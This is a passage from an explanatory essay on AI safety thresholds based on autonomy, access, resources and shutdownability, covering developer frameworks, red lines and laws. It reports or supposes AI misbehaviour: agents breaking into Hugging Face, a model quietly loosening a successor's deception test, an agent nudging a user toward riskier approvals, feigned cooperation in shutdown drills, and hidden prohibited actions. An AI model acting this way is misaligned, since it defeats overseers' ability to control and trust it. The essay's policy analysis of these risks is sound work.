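Bengio and colleagues propose a different boundary, suggesting that a system's degree of agency can help us tell "the dangerous competitor" from "the useful tool". They describe an agent by its intelligence, its goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and its affordances (the actions open to it), all of which come in degrees. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but can't move, and so has no affordances. A chess-playing program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, whereas a program that only estimated each side's chances would not be.

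They argue that a system needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act in the world to be at risk of escaping human control, so removing any one of the three would prevent most such cases. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals and be able to do almost nothing except answer questions. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well, and one gives a 30% chance that a new chemical process will cause an explosion while the other gives 2%. The system would average the two and answer 16%.

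Given its theories, the Scientist AI would have only one correct probability for each question, so it could not choose an answer for its effect on people. Developers could also use it to guard against harmful actions by other AI systems. If an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if that chance was above a limit people had set.

This would deal with motive, the first premise of the argument about competition, whereas a rule about approvals only gives someone a chance to refuse. But nobody has built such a system at the scale of today's leading models, and researchers have tried the methods only on much smaller problems. A trained network would also only approximate the correct probabilities. Bengio and colleagues accept that a goal could emerge by accident, so they also restrict what the system can do.

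### Approval in name only

One objection to all these boundaries is that human approval may provide little protection. At 100 actions an hour, the buyer has 36 seconds for each. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, she will see one about every twelve and a half working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Few people would still be reading carefully. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem, and add that a misaligned agent could exploit a bored user by gradually getting her to approve riskier actions.

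They also criticise safety tests that measure only whether an agent can complete a task, such as earning money, without help. If one agent can do it alone and another needs someone to click a button once, only the first passes, but they argue that the two are about equally dangerous in practice.

A system that only gives advice can also do great harm. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980, US computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and realised that the alarm was false. Mitchell and colleagues treat this as a warning about handing control to machines, but the computers had only given advice, and that was enough to start preparations for war. People caught the error because they had a second source of information, which a buyer lacks when they see only the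 purchasing system's own summary of an order.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge similar problems with their Scientist AI. Someone could ask it how to make a biological weapon, or turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. The person or program running this loop would supply the goal and the ability to act. Bengio and colleagues would use another copy of the Scientist AI to refuse dangerous questions, but they say technical safeguards are not enough and laws would also be needed.

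Some highly autonomous systems are close to harmless. Keep The Future Human, an essay arguing that AI should remain a controllable tool, puts a bot that bids in auctions among the least problematic kinds of AI, because it is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. It can waste its owner's money, but only as much as the owner has given it.

### Limits on power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather limit what AI systems have the power to do than how capable they are. In a guide to their essay AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that the path from a new ability to its effects on society is long, with many places to intervene. They think many of the limits on an AI system's power are and should be outside the system, so that it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, if a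 bank refuses to pay out more than $100,000 without a director's signature, an AI purchasing system doesn't escape that rule by getting better at purchasing.

They also think people can control AI systems without aligning them, meaning that restrictions could keep a system with the wrong goals from doing much damage. In their view this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

The attack on Hugging Face counts against that last remark, because OpenAI's restrictions failed to contain its agents. The attack also happened during a test, before anyone had deployed the agents for that kind of work. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the test environment was badly built and that better security would have held, and they may well be right. But a system that is very good at hacking or persuasion can weaken the kind of limit they rely on, since it might steal the director's signature or talk her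 into giving it. More capable systems therefore need stronger limits on their power, and someone has to know how capable they are.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept part of this. They plan to turn their agent-testing project into an early warning system for when agents reach the abilities needed for large effects in a given field. They think these abilities are necessary for such effects but not always sufficient, because people still have to put the agents to use.

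### What a useful threshold needs

In AI safety, a threshold is a point set in advance at which a developer or government must look more closely or add safeguards. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compares several kinds. The amount of computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm. An estimate of the probability and severity of harm is much closer to what people care about but is hard to make. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail, but no such records exist for AI. Tests of a model's abilities are easier to do than risk estimates and more closely related to harm than computing power, though they can miss how people will use the model.

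In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 what makes a good threshold. The experts generally wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify, that governments could enforce and that would still make sense as the technology changed. They also thought different thresholds should use different measures, one of which could be a system's level of autonomy. They worried that companies might underestimate risks to stay below a limit. The researchers didn't ask directly whether thresholds were a good idea, and some participants doubted that they were.

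A threshold is most useful if crossing it makes serious harm more likely, if someone can measure when a system crosses it, if the warning comes early enough, and if crossing it triggers a definite action. The ratings below are judgements based on the arguments and incidents already described.

| What the threshold measures | Link to harm | Ease of measurement | Warning time | Action it could trigger |
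|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (acting without approval) | Weak alone, strong if actions are irreversible | Good for settings, poor for real attention | Short | Restore approval for some actions |
| Access to other systems | Strong | Good for access people granted, poor for access a system stole | Fair | Withdraw passwords and connections |
| Control of resources | Fair, stronger as the amount grows | Good for known accounts, poor for hidden ones | Good | Cap spending or computing power |
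| Ability to be shut down | Strong for loss of control, weak for sudden harm | Fair, through drills | Poor without regular drills | Stop expanding the system's role |

A threshold based on autonomy can give little warning, because someone can remove an approval rule in a second. Resources usually take longer to build up. Suppose a system has $50,000, doubles it every month, and would be a serious problem at $50 million. It would reach that amount in about ten months. A rule that required an investigation at $1 million would leave people more than five months to act, if they could see all the money.

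Access is the most closely linked to the harm an agent can do next. The calculator agent can run all day unwatched because it can't reach anything important, whereas an agent that can issue payments or enter another company's computers needs watching even if it seldom acts. An outside inspector can also check a list of permissions. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack would have crossed a threshold based on such a list only when it was far too late, because nobody had given them permission to enter the company's computers. An access threshold therefore has to cover what a system can break into as well as what its owner allows, which again requires testing its abilities.

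Autonomy is more useful as one condition in a rule than as the whole rule. A ban on autonomous agents would forbid the auction bot but allow a weapons adviser whose every suggestion a tired officer accepts. A rule could instead require someone with independent information to approve any irreversible payment a system makes above a certain size, the case in which approval matters most. The company could check whether the approvals were real by occasionally slipping in a harmful order and seeing whether the buyer refused it.

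The ability to be shut down relates most closely to the worry about permanently losing control. The company could test it by switching off the purchasing system once a month and having people place the orders. The drill would show whether the switch worked and whether anyone still knew the suppliers. It would reveal less about a system that was only pretending to cooperate, because such a system would have good reason to accept shutdown in a drill and resist only when it expected the shutdown to be permanent.

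## How have developers and governments used autonomy as a safety threshold?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a threshold for autonomy in their first published safety policies, and all three have since replaced it. These thresholds were based on what a model could do without help, such as renting servers and running copies of itself, so they measured capability rather than autonomy in the ordinary sense of how much people let a system do.

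Developers' safety policies are voluntary and work in much the same way. A company picks an ability that could lead to severe harm, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies, including those of Meta, Amazon and xAI.

### Copies on rented hardware

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, came closest to combining autonomy and resources in one threshold. A model would reach "Autonomy level 1" if it could expand "its effective capacity in the world by autonomously acquiring resources" and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents".

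The purchasing system would qualify if it could earn its own money, use it to rent servers, install itself on them and keep paying the rent. Google DeepMind was concerned that a lack of resources would no longer limit the harm such a model could do, and that people might struggle to contain it if well-equipped criminals supported it.

A footnote defined autonomy as a risk of misuse, and the company left AI systems that act against people to later versions of the document. It had not yet decided which safeguards the autonomy level would require. It planned to test its models each time their effective compute, a measure that combines computing power, data and better algorithms, grew sixfold. The tests were meant to warn the company before a model reached the autonomy level. If safeguards weren't ready by then, the company would pause development or deployment, or add further checks.

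Version 2, released in February 2025, dropped the autonomy level. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that the first version had focused on misuse, and added a section on "the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control". The concern had shifted from criminals using a self-copying model to harm the model might do on its own.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, includes a test of "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches the level if it can learn enough about its surroundings, and get around basic oversight well enough, that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company must then assess the risk regularly, including the risk from its own staff's use of the model. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It may also accept the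 risk if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

Two higher levels concern AI research. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second when it can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. The main response to both is better protection against theft of the model. For the second, Google DeepMind recommends exceptional security but says the whole industry would have to adopt it.

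The 2026 tests don't include money or copying. A model that could rent servers and copy itself openly would have met the 2024 test but might not meet any of the new ones. The stealth test better fits the worry about permanently losing control, because a shutdown drill would miss a system that can hide. But it is harder to apply, because testers can count running copies more easily than they can measure how well a system avoids detection.

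An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the update as an improvement overall. It criticises the new governance section as thin and says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed "model autonomy" as one of four risk categories, alongside cyberattacks, persuasion, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. It set these levels for autonomy:

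| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when told to |
| Medium | Complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a cloud server or finishing a freelance job, or do well-specified coding on a small project |
| High | Do new, open-ended machine-learning work on a real codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement |
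| Critical | "Profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction", or copy itself out past current security, or do AI research without people |

OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was High or lower. A model that could earn a little money or rent a server could therefore still be released. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the framework but thought the High threshold for autonomy was too high.

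OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) split autonomy into three parts. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category, with tests and required safeguards. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication and adaptation became research categories, which OpenAI would study without setting thresholds. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without a person directing it. A model capable of autonomous replication and adaptation could keep itself running, copy itself, resist being switched off, obtain the resources to grow, and commit crimes, which together would cause severe harm.

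OpenAI explained that it tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said self-improvement qualified because AI abilities could accelerate in ways that are hard to track, with severe and perhaps irreversible consequences. It described the threat models for the other two parts as "not yet sufficiently mature".

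This is a fair reason to do more research, though the UK government's replication tests, also from 2025, show that at least the separate skills could be measured. OpenAI's definition is also narrow, because severe harm counts as replication only if the model causes it without using abilities that OpenAI tracks in other categories. A model that paid for its servers by hacking would probably count as a cybersecurity problem instead. OpenAI planned to start tracking replication if a model replicated itself.

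If a model reached the High level in any tracked category, OpenAI would have to report on its safeguards against misalignment. It could argue in that report that the model lacked the long-range autonomy to carry out the harmful task on its own. OpenAI was now treating autonomy as a condition that made other dangers worse.

Critics paid more attention to the looser rules on release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. Under OpenAI's text, the company could relax its safeguards only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it admitted the change publicly, and if its safeguards remained stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's reasons for splitting up autonomy were about evidence and measurement, so competition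 doesn't explain the whole revision.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack was a long series of actions that no person directed, which closely matches OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy. The company had called for research into this ability but not set a limit on it.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. By August 2026, it had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, but it had not yet updated the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

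OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in and the evidence about Astra as the reasons for going beyond the existing framework. For two weeks, OpenAI paused one kind of training on the latest models it planned to release. It also required stronger isolation for AI-written code and widened its monitoring. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

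By 18 November, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, from training to employee use to public release. The company now believes that the most advanced models should have no live internet access during training. These measures control what a model can access and how closely people watch it, without waiting for it to pass a test of autonomy.

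### Anthropic's changing tests

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began with replication and moved to AI research. The dates below come from the version history kept by Anthropic (2026).

| Version | Date | What the policy tested for |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Success on half of a set of tasks related to replication |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Autonomous AI research, with an earlier checkpoint at software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours |
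| 2.1 | March 2025 | The ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, separated from the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and AI that squeezes two years of progress into one |

Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, a model that passed the replication tasks needed the next level of safeguards. The second version made autonomy a checkpoint, so a model that reached it would need more testing but not automatically more safeguards. Anthropic said its first year with the policy had taught it to build in more flexibility. It also admitted to some lapses, including replacing the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, although the old text could be read as requiring an update. Critics thought the original threshold of passing half the tasks was clear and left no room for judgement.

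By early 2026 the research threshold had also become difficult to apply. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate entry-level research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the policy.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, fix the policy's shortcomings and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a more personal account by an employee, acknowledges a move away from "hard commitments" but says earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Critics replied that the company's supporters had promised delays without that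 condition. Both accounts can be true, since people can easily overlook a warning in a policy document when the public message is simpler.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development even if the policy did not require it to. It also clarified that the research threshold referred to the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Crossing the threshold requires capabilities to advance twice as fast. If AI tripled what each researcher got done, but a shortage of chips for experiments meant that capabilities advanced only one and a half times as fast, the company would not have crossed it.

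### The threat model for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its first system card under the new policy for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card describes a model's abilities and risks, and this one uses two "autonomy threat models", or descriptions of how a model could cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's threat model for early-stage misalignment covers AI systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". The danger is that such a system's actions could make a later global catastrophe permanently and substantially more likely. The model also covers systems that somebody directs towards this goal, "either deliberately or inadvertently".

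For example, suppose a company asks a model to maintain the code that tests its successor for deception. The company plans to reject the successor if it deceives testers in more than 1% of cases, but the model quietly raises this limit to 10%. If nobody notices, the company may release a dangerous successor and use it to build the next one. To do this, the first model would need a position of trust, as many employees have, but very little autonomy and no money, servers or copies of itself.

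In 2024, Google DeepMind described a model that became threatening by gathering resources outside its owner's control, whereas Anthropic describes one that does damage with resources its owner has let it use. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it uses the model heavily for programming, generating data and other work by agents. It had also made the model available to a limited group of customers. In an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, from February, Anthropic considers the "pathways" of sabotage inside other AI developers and sabotage of decisions in major governments.

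Anthropic declared that this threat model applied to Mythos Preview and to some of its earlier models. This is the clearest case of a developer saying that a model has crossed a threshold defined partly by autonomy. A separate risk assessment followed, which found the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The finding did not by itself require Anthropic to stop using the model. Under a threshold like this, the company has to defend its decision, which is useful if outsiders can check the defence.

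Anthropic acknowledged some weaknesses in its evidence. Its models had occasionally taken clearly prohibited actions and, even more rarely, had seemed to hide them deliberately. Late in testing, the company discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and trust its monitoring too much. It also found it "alarming" that the world seemed to be moving quickly towards superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry.

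The other threat model covers AI that could replace or dramatically speed up large, first-rate research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself. Anthropic decided that this threat model did not apply to Mythos Preview. The model had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up its research. That conclusion now seems less secure, because METR visited Anthropic in the autumn and then attributed most of the company's acceleration over the past year to help from AI.

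Most public discussion of Mythos Preview was about hacking. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argued that policymakers should consider both what a criminal might ask the model to do and what the model would do if given a difficult goal, some autonomy and poorly enforced limits. The break-ins that came to light in July largely happened under those last conditions.

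### Grades for the frameworks

In 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve safety frameworks from AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries where accidents can be catastrophic. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

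The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, graded AI companies from A to F in its December 2025 index. A panel of independent experts assigned the grades using evidence the institute had collected on 35 indicators in six areas, one of which was safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind got a C. No company got higher than a D for existential safety, which includes plans for controlling systems more capable than people.

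SaferAI and the institute's panel both judged the policies weak, but they measured slightly different things. SaferAI's percentages depend on how it weights its criteria, and a low score may reflect missing detail in a document more than careless behaviour. The panel could take behaviour into account, but only what companies disclosed or outsiders had discovered. Both sets of grades predate the 2026 revisions, so they don't show whether Anthropic's move from fixed thresholds to risk reports made its policy better or worse.

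### Red lines from Beijing

Scientists have proposed stricter limits than any of the companies. In March 2024 a group that included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists, met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines for AI. Two concerned AI systems replicating themselves and increasing their own power, and the rest concerned weapons, cyberattacks and deception.

On replication, the scientists said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Because the rule limits what a system is able to do, a model with the necessary skills might already violate this rule even if it had never tried to copy itself, unless its surroundings made copying impossible. Companies can still copy their models onto new servers, as they do every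 day, because the rule allows copying that humans approve and assist.

Under the red line on power, no AI system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence". This restricts conduct, so a system that is able to gain power can still comply. But the statement does not define "unduly". If the purchasing system persuades the finance director to double its budget because steel prices are rising, it has increased its power, but most people would probably call that good purchasing unless it exaggerated the rise. A usable rule would need to specify how an inspector could distinguish undue increases in power from acceptable ones.

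The Beijing statement was not binding, but governments soon used similar language. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union recognised that AI could pose severe risks by evading human oversight, including by replicating without explicit human approval. China did not sign, but in September a Chinese standards committee published an official safety framework that makes very nearly the claim examined here. It describes a future risk that AI would acquire outside resources, replicate itself, seek power and try to take control from humans.

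Neither text set a measurable limit. Governments have found it easier to agree to keep humans in control of a single decision than to agree on a general limit for autonomy. In November 2024, for instance, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Loss of control in law

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. This definition covers the auction bot as well as the most advanced models, so it can't be used to tell which systems are dangerous.

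The EU AI Act also considers autonomy in its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The European Commission can also designate models below that figure, and it may consider a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use, among other factors.

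A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of these models can comply. One of the four risks they must always assess is loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to goal changes among the possible causes. The code treats a model's abilities separately from its tendencies and its access to tools, which fits the evidence better than a single scale of autonomy. Developers set their own thresholds for unacceptable risk, subject to the Commission's supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

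California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to assess catastrophic risks, including those from using a model inside the company. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of three things:

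- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the second item, autonomy counts only when it comes with a serious crime and enormous harm. The item also covers an AI system that takes other people's resources, but a theft of $2 million would be far below the limit. The law is less clear about how much a person has to do for oversight to be "meaningful". If an AI purchasing system disguises a theft as an invoice and a human buyer approves it, a court might have to decide whether that approval was meaningful oversight.

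Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around its controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might therefore not have to be reported.

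These laws have affected how companies classify risks. OpenAI says it wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet specific regulatory obligations, and the framework includes a risk tier for loss of control. OpenAI's voluntary 2025 framework divided that concern between self-improvement and several research categories. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework, with thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

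### Limiting the gap between AI and people

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of boundary in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, arguing that even a system that shared human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable.

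The first threshold would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge how advanced a model is. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

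Developers can calculate perplexity early and with little computation, but it doesn't directly measure autonomy or resources. Two agents built on the same model have the same perplexity, even if one can only answer questions and the other controls a bank account. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

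OpenAI said common standards would let a company be careful without falling behind its rivals, and cited the cost of its own pause in September. The proposal is a sensible answer to the problem that had weakened the voluntary policies, but it leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. On the same day, Amodei proposed legislation on the pace of AI development.
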